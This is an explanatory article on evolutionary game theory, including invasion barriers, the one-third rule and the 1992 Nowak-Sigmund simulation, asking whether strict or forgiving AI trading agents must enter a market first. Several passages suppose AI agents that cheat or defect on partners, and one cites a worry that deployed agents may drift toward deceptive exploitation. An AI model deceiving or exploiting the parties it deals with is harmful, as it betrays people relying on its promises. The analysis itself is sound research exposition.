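# Does the order in which AI agent strategies enter a population decide whether cooperation emerges?

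## Strategies, populations and three meanings of order

Suppose many companies use AI agents to trade on one online market, and the same agents deal with each other week after week. In each deal, an agent can deliver what it promised or cheat. If the first agents on the market forgive every breach, do cheating agents take over? Would they still take over if the first agents were stricter and stopped delivering to any agent that had cheated them?

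Questions of this kind belong to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when the successful ones multiply. The field began more than fifty years ago with models of fights between animals (García and Traulsen, 2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*), and researchers now use its tools to study populations of language-model agents. They replace the market with a small game and the traders with a few simple rules, then work out which rules spread. The answer depends on the game, the rules and how the population changes.

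### The game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980. The table gives the points a player earns in one round.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

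A player scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators would get 3. Nothing in a single round prevents this worse result, but repeated play can. If a partner never cooperates again after a defection, a player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected total as soon as the players can expect more than one further round. Taking turns at defecting is also worse than steady cooperation, because it gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

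Theorists often prefer a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns b while the cooperator loses c. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) note in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that this game is easy to handle because a player's total depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on which moves coincided. Axelrod's payoffs lack that property because 5 + 0 does not equal 3 + 1, so an exact threshold from one game does not carry over to the other.

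### Four strategies and one mistake

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every round. This literature relies mostly on four very simple ones. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit for tat (GTFT) does the same, except that after a defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability q. TFT is strict, since it defects after every defection. GTFT is forgiving because it sometimes cooperates after a defection, and ALLC is the most forgiving because it always does.

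Here are five rounds of play, with C for cooperation and D for defection, and the first player's move written first.

| Pairing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC and ALLD | CD | CD | CD | CD | CD | 0 and 25 |
| TFT and ALLD | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD | 4 and 9 |
| TFT and TFT | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 15 and 15 |
| TFT and TFT, first player defects by mistake in round 2 | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 13 and 13 |
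| GTFT and GTFT, same mistake, forgiven at once | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC | 17 and 12 |

TFT loses only one round to ALLD, which wins their match 9 to 4. ALLD would have earned 25 against ALLC, and two TFT players earn 15 each when they play each other.

The fourth row shows TFT's weakness. Noise means errors, where a player either makes the wrong move or misreads the other's. One error between two TFT players starts an echo, in which they take turns defecting because each copies the other's last move. This continues until another error, which may restore cooperation or lock both into steady defection. GTFT can end the echo without another error. With q at one third, a single error leads on average to two further defections before one player cooperates instead of retaliating.

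If GTFT forgives a defection with probability q, ALLD earns 1 + 4q points a round against it, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation once q is above one half. A strategy that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns more than 3 points a round once q is above one third. In the donation game, the corresponding limit for ALLD is 1 − c/b, and *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives GTFT exactly that value. GTFT can therefore forgive some defections without making exploitation profitable, but it can't forgive all of them.

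These strategies can sanction a partner only by withholding cooperation. In the donation game, this has no immediate cost, because the player who withholds saves c while the partner goes without b. In costly punishment, a player pays to make another worse off. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, analyse a group game with this kind of punishment. Players may contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally among the participants. Some contributors also pay to fine each participant who contributed nothing.

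The distinction matters most in groups, where a player who stops contributing hurts cooperators as well as defectors, while a fine can hit the defector alone, as *When Punishment Pays* points out. People seem to treat withholding help and direct punishment as partial substitutes. In the field experiment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, 19.8% of subjects punished a norm violator directly when they could not withhold help from that person, and 9.4% did so when they could.

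TFT became famous through Axelrod's two tournaments. The first had 14 submitted programs and one Axelrod added that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds. TFT was the simplest entry and came first, averaging 504 points a match, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. It also won the second tournament, against 62 other programs, although the entrants knew the earlier result. Both victories depended on the setting. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, note that TFT can never outscore the partner it is playing. When they recast the first tournament as group stages with a final, TFT won in only 11% of the possible draws. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran that tournament 25,000 times using its surviving code, and TFT won about 63% of the reruns. They also found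 that the original field suited TFT especially well, and that it dropped out of the top ten when they flipped one move in a hundred at random.

### How success changes a population

In a tournament, the mix of competitors is fixed. In a population, strategies that earn more become more common, which changes what every strategy earns next.

For a very large population the standard model is proportional growth, or the replicator equation. If strategy i has share x_i and earns f_i on average, and the population as a whole earns f̄, then

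dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when its earnings are above average, and it grows faster when its lead or its current share is larger. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.

For example, suppose ALLC, TFT and ALLD play ten-round matches without mistakes, and any two players are equally likely to meet. The table gives the average points per round for the strategy on the left.

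| | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1.4 | 1 |

If the population starts with a third of each strategy, ALLD earns about 2.5 points, TFT 2.3 and ALLC 2, so the defectors grow fastest and reach roughly two fifths of the population. But their lead comes from exploiting ALLC. As ALLC players become scarce, TFT moves ahead, because its players still earn 3 points from one another. The defectors die out, and TFT ends with well over four fifths of the population.

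Now start with 90% ALLC and 5% each of the other two. This is close to the market on which nearly all the first agents forgive everything. The defectors multiply so quickly that TFT shrinks to 2 or 3% before the victims run out. Its players then hardly ever meet each other, and ALLD takes the whole population. Reverse the proportions, with 90% TFT and 5% each of ALLC and ALLD, and the defectors decline from the first moment. In this toy market, at least, the answer to both opening questions is yes. (The share that TFT needs in order to gain on defectors is its invasion barrier, and it depends heavily on the length of the matches.)

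Match length can reverse the outcome. Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, a teaching page from a game theory software library, runs the replicator equation on all 32 strategies for a two-round game, and the population ends in full defection. The same equation leads to cooperation when applied to the 15 programs of Axelrod's first tournament, which played 200-round matches.

Real populations are finite, and in small ones chance affects which strategies spread. The Moran process is the usual model. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, a copy of one individual replaces another chosen at random. More successful individuals are more likely to be copied. With a small probability, called the mutation rate, the newcomer gets a random strategy instead. A strategy reaches fixation when it has taken over the whole population, which then stays unchanged until the next mutation.

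Two differences from proportional growth matter for the question of order. A strategy that has vanished can come back, and a lone mutant can take over by chance. A mutant with no advantage takes over a population of size N with probability 1/N, so selection favours a mutant if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N. Random effects shrink as N grows, and the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) recovers the replicator equation as an approximation for large populations.

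### What reproduction stands for among AI agents

The same equation can apply without births or deaths. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) proves that it describes a very large population whose members compare payoffs and copy those who did better. Among AI agents, this copying can happen when an operator duplicates the configuration that earned the most last month, a firm imitates the instructions of a rival's agent, a developer retrains a model on records of profitable deals, or customers switch products.

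Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 users of AI assistants who imitate each other. Each user has a choice of language model and a general instruction to act either selfishly or for the collective good. After a set of games, a user compares results with a random peer and may copy the peer's model and instruction, with a probability that rises with the gap in payoffs. The user never sees the exact strategy behind the peer's success, which is realistic because few users could read it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the replicator equation to agents that run on the language model Kimi-K2, starting from equal shares of three types. The worry is that if deceptive strategies consistently earn more, deployed agents may drift towards exploitation whatever their original objectives were.

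The analogy is loose in places. Fitness here means whatever the person copying a strategy can see and cares about, usually private profit rather than the health of the market. A large vendor can also change the behaviour of thousands of agents with one update, whereas the Moran process replaces one individual at a time. Mutation fits better. In cultural evolution, García and Traulsen interpret it as a mistake in imitation or a deliberate experiment, and the launch of a newly designed agent is an example of the second.

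### Starting mix, succession and entry route

Someone who asks whether strict agents must come first may be asking about the starting mix, meaning each strategy's share of the population on the first day. In the ten-round example, the same three strategies led to opposite outcomes when their opening shares differed. García and Traulsen describe the same dependence for TFT and ALLD, either of which can prevail under the replicator equation depending on where the population begins. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, varies the starting mix in a Moran process with 12 agents whose strategies language models wrote. One mix has four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and the other has eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

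The question may instead concern succession, the sequence in which strategies rise and fall. Baek and colleagues consider a population of 100 players who occasionally make mistakes. A single TFT mutant takes over a population of pure ALLD with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected from chance alone. Once everyone plays TFT, an ALLC mutant can invade easily, because unconditional cooperators do not get drawn into repeated retaliation after a mistake. ALLD then replaces ALLC, and the cycle repeats.

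Order can also mean the entry route, which is which newcomers can arise from which residents. García and Traulsen write each strategy as three digits, for the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. ALLD is 111 and TFT is 001. If a newcomer may differ from the residents in only one digit, a population of defectors cannot produce a TFT player until an intermediate appears, such as 101, which defects once and then copies the other player. If any strategy can appear at any time, TFT can arise directly. Software allows both, because a developer can adjust one line of an existing agent's instructions, which produces a similar agent, or write a new agent with any strategy.

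Strategies can become dominant one after another even when they all entered at the same time, so such a succession is not evidence about entry order. In the ten-round example, TFT became dominant only after ALLD had peaked, yet all three strategies were present from the start. The same holds for the simulation that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, the best-known case of strict players creating the conditions for forgiving ones to spread. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, it began with 100 randomly chosen strategies in equal shares. The strict strategies rose early because of the other strategies present at the time.

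The difference matters to anyone about to release agents. If strict strategies become common on their own in a mixed population, nobody has to hold the forgiving ones back, as long as enough strict ones are present. To show that forgiving agents must wait, an experiment would have to keep the set of strategies the same and change only the time at which each one can enter.

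## How many reciprocators it takes to displace defectors

We can settle part of the question without an experiment by calculating how many reciprocators must join a market of ALLD agents to earn more than the defectors. Reciprocators can be strict (TFT) or forgiving (GTFT). If it takes only slightly more GTFT agents than TFT agents, there is little reason to introduce TFT first. If it takes far more, TFT may be the only one of the two that can displace defectors.

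### The invasion barrier

The matches in the earlier example lasted exactly ten rounds. A player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it, so theorists usually leave the end open. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability w, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is again ten when w = 0.9. García and Traulsen use this setup to compare ALLC, TFT and ALLD.

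The calculation uses the donation game, with its cost c and benefit b. GTFT cooperates with a defector in the first round, and in every later round it does so with probability q. Since a match has w/(1 − w) later rounds on average, the expected number of times GTFT cooperates with a defector is

k = 1 + qw/(1 − w).

For TFT, q is 0 and k is 1. For ALLC, q is 1 and k is the length of the match. The totals below are the expected values over a whole match for the strategy on the left.

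| | Against GTFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| GTFT | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −ck |
| ALLD | bk | 0 |

Now let a share x of the population play GTFT and the rest ALLD, with any two players equally likely to meet. GTFT earns x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)ck on average, and ALLD earns xbk. The two are equal when x is

x* = ck / [(b − c)(1/(1 − w) − k)].

This is the invasion barrier, below which reciprocators dwindle and above which they take over. The numerator is what a reciprocator loses to a defector over a match. In the denominator, 1/(1 − w) − k is the number of rounds in which the reciprocator withholds cooperation from a defector. Forgiveness therefore raises the barrier both by increasing this loss and by reducing the number of those rounds.

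Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Two reciprocators then earn an average of 20 points each when they play each other. Against a defector, TFT loses 1 point and withholds cooperation for an average of nine rounds, so its barrier is 1/(2 × 9), or about 5.6% of the population. GTFT with q = 1/3 cooperates with a defector four times on average and withholds cooperation for six rounds, so its barrier is 4/(2 × 6), or about 33%. In a market with 1,000 agents, TFT therefore needs about 56 and GTFT about 334.

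The barrier also explains why TFT failed in the market where 90% of the agents were ALLC. TFT's share had fallen to 2 or 3%, below its barrier against ALLD, which is about 5.9% with Axelrod's payoffs and ten rounds.

Longer matches help strict reciprocators much more than forgiving ones. The next table shows the barrier for several levels of forgiveness, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Chance q of forgiving a defection | 10 rounds on average | 100 rounds on average | Limit for very long matches |
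|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 61% | 51% | 50% |
| 2/3 | cannot displace ALLD | cannot displace ALLD | 100% |

TFT loses payoff to a defector only on its first move, so its barrier falls towards zero as matches get longer. GTFT keeps losing payoff to defectors throughout the match, so its barrier in very long matches approaches cq / [(b − c)(1 − q)], which doesn't depend on match length.

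The last row matters most for the question of order. A forgiveness of 1 − c/b, here two thirds, is the highest level at which a settled population can resist defectors in very long matches. At exactly that level, the barrier reaches 100%. (In shorter matches the limit is a little lower, at 1 − c/(bw), or 0.63 in the ten-round example.) So the most forgiving strategy that can persist once everyone uses it cannot displace defectors, at least when players meet at random.

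### When reciprocators meet their own kind

Agents in a real market may not meet at random. Firms in one industry may buy the same agent and trade mainly among themselves, or an agent may return to partners that have served it well. With assortment r, a player meets another player with the same strategy in a share r of its matches and a random member of the population in the rest.

Let the reciprocators be so rare that a random partner is almost certainly a defector. A reciprocator then earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in a share r of its matches and loses ck in the rest. Defectors earn nothing from one another. The reciprocators therefore do better, and spread, if r(b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than (1 − r)ck, which means

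r > ck / [(b − c)/(1 − w) + ck].

In the worked example, this comes to 1/21 (about 4.8%) for TFT, 4/24 (16.7%) for GTFT with q = 1/3, and 10/30 (33%) for ALLC. The figure for ALLC is c/b however long the match is, since ALLC makes no use of repetition. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a 2013 paper that combines kinship and reciprocity in one model, gives the same threshold for unconditional cooperators. Biologists use this rule for altruism among relatives, but the paper points out that r only has to describe how likely players are to meet their own kind, whether or not they are related.

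Frequent meetings between players of the same strategy are the main theoretical reason why strictness need not come first. With random meetings, GTFT needs a third of the population before it gains on the defectors. If one match in six or slightly more is with its own kind, a handful of GTFT players is enough. Even GTFT with q = 2/3, which can't displace ALLD from any starting share in the ten-round example with random meetings, spreads from a handful once more than 26% of its matches are with its own kind. TFT still has by far the lowest threshold for displacing defectors, but the more generous strategies can displace them too.

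The reciprocators also don't face a second barrier later on. A reciprocator gains (b − c)/(1 − w) + ck when another reciprocator replaces one of its defecting partners. A defector gains bk from the same replacement, which is never more, so the reciprocators' lead never shrinks as they spread. Assortment below the threshold still helps by lowering the share of reciprocators needed. If 10% of matches are with a player's own kind, the share GTFT needs drops from 33% to about 15%.

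Defectors earn nothing from each other, so a group of them entering a population of reciprocators does worse the more its members meet each other.

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) combines repetition and assortment in simulations where players can use any strategy that a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, can carry out. With repetition alone, the population swings between cooperation and defection and spends substantially more time defecting. Adding a small amount of assortment produces high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. Assortment therefore matters beyond the two-strategy formula, but this doesn't show that the first successful strategies could have been forgiving.

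It is uncertain how much assortment (r) a market of AI agents would have. Assortment depends on whether agents with the same strategy meet, and agents of the same brand may not share a strategy, because two customers can give the same product opposite instructions. Defectors that choose their partners would also look for the most forgiving ones, which would lower r and could make it negative.

### A single newcomer in a finite population

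Under proportional growth, a lone TFT player among defectors always fails because it starts below the barrier. In a finite population, chance can carry it over the barrier. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) calculates how often this happens in the Moran process.

Let there be N players, i of whom use the new strategy. A player's fitness, which sets its chance of being copied, is 1 − s plus s times its average payoff. The number s is the intensity of selection: at s = 0 payoffs make no difference, and the larger it is, the more they count. If the newcomers have fitness f_i and the residents g_i, a single newcomer takes over the whole population with probability

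ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_k Π_i g_i/f_i),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and, for each k, the product covers i from 1 to k. (This k is only a counter and has nothing to do with GTFT's cooperation.) As before, selection favours the takeover if ρ is higher than 1/N.

When s is small, this formula reduces to a simple rule. The ratio g_i/f_i is roughly 1 − sD_i, where D_i is the newcomers' lead in payoff when there are i of them. D_i appears in N − i of the products, so ρ exceeds 1/N when the sum of all the terms (N − i)D_i is positive. Early leads have the most weight because newcomers that die out early never reach the later stages.

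These weights fall in a straight line towards zero as the newcomers increase, so in a large population the weighted average of the newcomers' share is one third. The lead D_i also changes in a straight line, so the sum is positive if the newcomers are ahead when they make up one third of the population. Selection therefore favours the takeover if the invasion barrier is below one third, which is called the one-third rule. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives a more intuitive explanation, that an invader interacts with its own type one third of the time on average over the course of an invasion.

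In the worked example, TFT's barrier of 5.6% is well below the one-third threshold. Under the small-population version of the rule, selection favours TFT with as few as three players. GTFT with q = 1/3 happens to have a barrier of exactly one third in this example, and selection works very slightly against it at every finite population size. With q = 0.3, selection favours GTFT in populations of 32 or more. Longer matches bring the barrier below one third even when q = 1/3.

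The table shows roughly how large these differences are by applying the full formula to the worked example with 100 players and random meetings. In this example, a newcomer with no effect on fitness would take over the population 1% of the time.

| Single newcomer among ALLD | Barrier | Takes over, s = 0.001 | Takes over, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 5.6% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 33% | 0.99% | 0.75% |
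| ALLC | cannot displace ALLD | 0.6% | less than 0.001% |

With the weaker selection, strict and forgiving newcomers have similarly low chances of success. With selection ten times stronger, TFT succeeds about three and a half times as often as GTFT, and ALLC has almost no chance. The case for introducing strict agents first therefore depends on how closely copying follows payoff. If operators choose their agents mostly for reasons unrelated to profit, which strategy arrives first hardly matters.

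The one-third rule assumes a large population of constant size in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, only two strategies are present, and selection is weak. The larger the population, the weaker selection must be. Nowak and colleagues show that, for any fixed intensity of selection, if a newcomer does worse than the defectors when rare, its chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows. Very small populations are also bad for TFT, because helping one partner then means helping a large share of the competition. Compared with pure chance, TFT is most likely to take over in populations of intermediate size.

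Matches must also be long enough for selection to favor TFT replacing defectors. With Axelrod's payoffs and weak selection, they must average more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four and more than 3 in a large population.

The rule holds for many ways of modelling reproduction. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret with proving it for a huge number of the processes population geneticists use. But the rule can fail under other assumptions. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), under strong selection residents are stable under the same condition as in an infinite population, and ALLD meets that condition against TFT. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) finds that some ways of turning payoff into fitness reverse the rule, so that selection favours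 a newcomer whose barrier is above one third.

Population growth is probably the most relevant exception to the one-third rule for a new market. In simulations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that stronger selection could raise a newcomer's chances in a growing population even when its barrier was one third or higher. It also found that faster growth lowers the chance of takeover when the barrier is large. A forgiving newcomer could therefore do better or worse in a young, expanding market than the rule predicts.

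Baek and colleagues give the probability of 0.013 for a lone TFT player among 99 defectors under different assumptions from those in the worked example. Their matches never end, players carry out the wrong move 1% of the time, and the intensity of selection is 0.1. In an endless match, the one round that TFT loses to a defector has no effect on the average payoff, so a lone TFT player earns about the same as the defectors around it. TFT players have an advantage only once there are two of them, and getting from one to two depends on luck.

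A probability of 0.013 means that TFT would need about 77 separate attempts on average to take over, compared with 100 for a strategy that selection neither favors nor opposes. Selection favors TFT, but a lone TFT player still disappears 98.7% of the time. Defectors also come back, and over the long run the population in this model spends 61.9% of its time in ALLD. A developer who wants reciprocity to take hold would do better to launch many agents at once than to release them one at a time, because a large launch can put them over the barrier from the start. A vendor with 40% of the example market could do this even with GTFT.

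### Errors, other strategies and agents that adapt

The barrier formula assumes that nobody makes a mistake. Mistakes cut into what reciprocators earn from each other, and they hurt TFT most. In the endless matches of Baek and colleagues, two TFT players end up halfway between the payoff for mutual cooperation and the payoff for mutual defection. In the ten-round example the damage is small, since with a 1% error rate only about one match in six contains any mistake. The longer the match, the more errors matter, and it is in long matches that TFT's barrier is lowest. (How much forgiveness pays best under noise is a separate calculation.)

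The formula also covers only two strategies, and a third can remove the barrier. Suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies the other player. Among defectors it never cooperates, so it earns the same as they do and can become common by chance. If it made up the whole population, its members would earn nothing from each other, while in the worked example a lone TFT player would earn about 9 points a match and a lone GTFT player about 15. Forgiving players could then spread from a single individual, without needing TFT to come first.

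Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, note that such stepping stones are always available unless players make mistakes. If a defector cooperates by accident, suspicious tit for tat cooperates in reply, at a cost of c. Errors thus give defectors a small edge, so suspicious tit for tat can no longer enter the population without a disadvantage. Without errors, suspicious tit for tat removes the need for a strict strategy that begins by cooperating, though it is itself strict because it answers every defection with a defection.

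These calculations assume that defectors never change their behaviour, but an AI agent might. If an agent that used to defect meets GTFT and can work out how GTFT responds, defecting saves it c now but lowers the chance that GTFT cooperates in the next round by 1 − q. This reduces the agent's payoff by w(1 − q)b on average. In the example with q = 1/3, the agent would save 1 point and lose 1.8, so it does better to cooperate. This holds as long as q is below 1 − c/(bw), or 0.63, the same limit at which the barrier reaches 100%. Among partners that adapt in this way, the first forgiving agent would not need others like it to succeed. ALLC would still fail, because its partners lose nothing by defecting.

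## The 1992 simulation in which strict players opened the way for forgiving ones

The barrier calculation sets one kind of reciprocator against ALLD. In a 1992 *Nature* paper, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of about a hundred strategies, nearly all chosen at random. Each strategy's share of the population grew or shrank according to what it earned. In most runs the defectors took over. But if one of the strategies was TFT, or very close to it, the defectors rose first, TFT displaced them, and GTFT then displaced TFT.

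### A hundred points in a square

Each strategy in the simulation consists of two probabilities. A player cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q, the chance of forgiveness, if the other player defected. Theorists call these strategies reactive. Each one is a point (p, q) in a square, with ALLD at (0, 0), ALLC at (1, 1), TFT at (1, 0) and GTFT on the edge between TFT and ALLC. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) still uses this square to study agents that learn from play.

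Nowak and Sigmund assumed that every player makes mistakes, so they excluded probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Their TFT was (0.99, 0.01), which means that once in a hundred moves it does the opposite of what TFT prescribes.

The matches are endless, so the first move has no effect on the average. Suppose a player cooperates in a fraction m of all rounds, and a partner with probabilities p′ and q′ cooperates in a fraction m′. Each responds to the other's last move, which means that m = q + (p − q)m′ and m′ = q′ + (p′ − q′)m. Solving the two equations gives

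m = [q + (p − q)q′] / [1 − (p − q)(p′ − q′)],

and swapping the two players gives m′. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. In Axelrod's game these are 3, 1, 5 and 0. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, shows that the two players' moves in any one round are statistically independent, so the player's average payoff per round is

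E = Rmm′ + Sm(1 − m′) + T(1 − m)m′ + P(1 − m)(1 − m′).

With Axelrod's payoffs this comes to 1 + 4m′ − m − mm′.

All strategies start with equal shares of the population. In every generation, the simulation multiplies each strategy's share by its average payoff and divides the result by the population's average payoff. No new strategy enters after the start.

### The strategy that random sampling missed

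In the Discover magazine article *Forgiveness Math*, Bass (1993) recounts how the two men found the result by accident. They ran their first simulations on Nowak's laptop over Christmas in Vienna. They had no random number generator, so Nowak wrote one, and the generous strategies won every time. Back in Oxford, Nowak discovered that his generator was biased and produced some strategies, including TFT, too often. With a proper generator, ALLD kept winning. After two weeks, they noticed that including as little as 1% TFT in the starting population reversed the outcome.

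The published version kept the same starting share. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random and added (0.99, 0.01) by hand, so it made up 1% of the population if all the strategies started with equal shares.

A random draw of 99 strategies usually includes none close to TFT. The region where p is above 0.95 and q is below 0.05 covers only 0.25% of the square, so all 99 points miss it about 78% of the time. Nowak's first random number generator was biased and happened to produce a strategy there.

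### From exploiters to retaliators to forgivers

The payoff formula shows why the strategies follow one another. The table gives the average points per round for four strategies, with their partners in roughly the order in which they become common. The first column represents the initial population, since a typical random strategy cooperates about half the time and its moves depend little on what its partner does.

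| | Against a coin-tosser | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD (0.01, 0.01) | 2.99 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.21 |
| TFT (0.99, 0.01) | 2.25 | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.96 |
| GTFT (0.99, 0.3) | 2.03 | 0.73 | 2.92 | 2.97 |
| ALLC (0.99, 0.99) | 1.52 | 0.04 | 2.96 | 2.97 |

At first ALLD, which always defects, scores highest because few strategies retaliate. Strategies that cooperate regardless of what their partners do decline fastest. As they become rarer, defectors mostly meet each other, and their score drops from about 3 points a round to about 1.

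TFT now earns almost as much from defectors as they earn from one another, 1.02 points against 1.03, and more than twice as much from another TFT player. If these were the only two strategies, TFT's invasion barrier would be just 0.8% or so. In the full simulation, other retaliators help TFT cross it. *Reactive Strategies* (Júnior, da Silva and Wardil, 2014) describes the shift from ALLD to TFT as a movement along the strategies that almost never forgive. Among these, a slightly more reciprocal strategy can spread as long as the residents return cooperation more than a quarter of the time.

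When most of the population plays tit-for-tat (TFT), the more forgiving generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) scores higher. GTFT scores 2.92 points against TFT, while TFT scores 2.25 against itself, so GTFT can grow from any share, however small.

Bass puts the first turning point at about 100 generations and the second at about 300. Other versions of the simulation run at different speeds. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, used 121 evenly spaced strategies. TFT had all but eliminated ALLD by generation 250, and strategies with q at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then dominated in turn over a run of 12,000 generations. In a version with 225 strategies in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a strategy with q = 0.08 overtook TFT around generation 750, and the population moved in further steps to q = 0.36, the available value nearest to one third. (Nowak's later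 account in Scientific American's *Why We Help* has TFT giving way within 20 generations, but he describes simulations with random mutations.)

Forgiveness rises in small steps because more forgiving strategies lose more of their share while defectors dominate. When nearly everyone plays ALLD, TFT keeps 99% of its share from one generation to the next, a strategy with q = 0.1 keeps about 90%, one with q = 0.3 keeps 71%, and ALLC keeps only 4%. Once TFT is dominant, the strategy with q = 0.3 earns more than the one with q = 0.1, but it starts from a much smaller share.

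### What mistakes do to two TFT players

TFT declines because of mistakes, which keep moving two TFT players between mutual cooperation, alternating defection and mutual defection. Over an endless match, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns to defect. Each player therefore averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round, a quarter less than with unbroken cooperation and the same as if each chose every move by coin toss.

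Rarer mistakes do not help in an endless match. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the first quarrel starts later, but each quarrel lasts ten times longer.

The kind of mistake does matter. The figure of 2.25 assumes that players defect by accident as often as they cooperate by accident. Sigmund also considers the case where only cooperation can fail, for example because a player who wants to help has run out of money. No accident can then end a spell of mutual defection. Two TFT players eventually defect forever and earn no more than two ALLD players, so in endless matches TFT can no longer drive out defectors. In a market of AI agents, failed deliveries are probably much more common than accidental ones, so this seriously limits what plain TFT could achieve there.

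### How much forgiveness pays

Suppose everyone returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, and one player has just defected by mistake. The partner can retaliate or let it pass. The player who made the mistake will cooperate in the next round, because the partner's last move was cooperative, so retaliating earns the partner T instead of R. But one round later the other player answers that retaliation with a defection, with probability 1 − q, and the partner then gets S instead of R. Forgiving is better if

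(1 − q)(R − S) > T − R, which means q < 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

If the quarrel continues, the same gain and loss recur with a lower probability, so the threshold does not change.

In Axelrod's game, retaliating gains a player 2 points but loses 3 if the other player retaliates in turn. Tit-for-tat (TFT) players always do, apart from further mistakes, so forgiving scores higher among them. As the population becomes more forgiving, retaliation becomes less likely and the expected loss shrinks. When players forgive a third of defections (q = 1/3), the expected loss equals the 2-point gain, so extra forgiveness brings no further benefit.

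The population must also keep ALLD out, so q has to stay below (R − P)/(T − P), which for Axelrod's payoffs is the limit of one half found earlier. The best level of forgiveness is the lower of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

For Axelrod's payoffs, the result is 1/3. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, the value GTFT has there. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit the formula to Per Molander, who compared the payoffs of pairs of strategies without any population dynamics. Nowak and Sigmund added a process that leads from a population full of defectors to this level of forgiveness.

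### Sigmund's police force

Interpreting the result, Sigmund told Bass, "To get cooperation you need a police force, but then the police die out." He said GTFT is not strong enough to establish cooperation. In his 2010 book, he made the stronger claim that GTFT can never beat ALLD on its own and needs TFT as a catalyst.

This is right for strategies that start with 1% of the population and meet at random. A GTFT with q = 0.3 needs about 29% of the population to gain on the ALLD in the table, while TFT needs 0.8%. But "never" is too strong, because GTFT can displace defectors without TFT if it starts above its threshold or meets other GTFT players often enough.

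The comparison with police is also loose, since TFT only withholds cooperation and does not accept a loss to punish. TFT disappears because its players keep punishing each other for accidents, not because it is no longer needed. Grim points out that a TFT that never made mistakes would block the rise of GTFT, because GTFT would earn exactly the same against TFT as TFT earns against itself.

The simulation is good evidence that a strict strategy was needed. Nowak and Sigmund compared populations with and without TFT, and cooperation usually failed without it. TFT also rose before GTFT did. But they did not test whether TFT had to arrive first, because no run introduced TFT or the forgiving strategies after the first generation.

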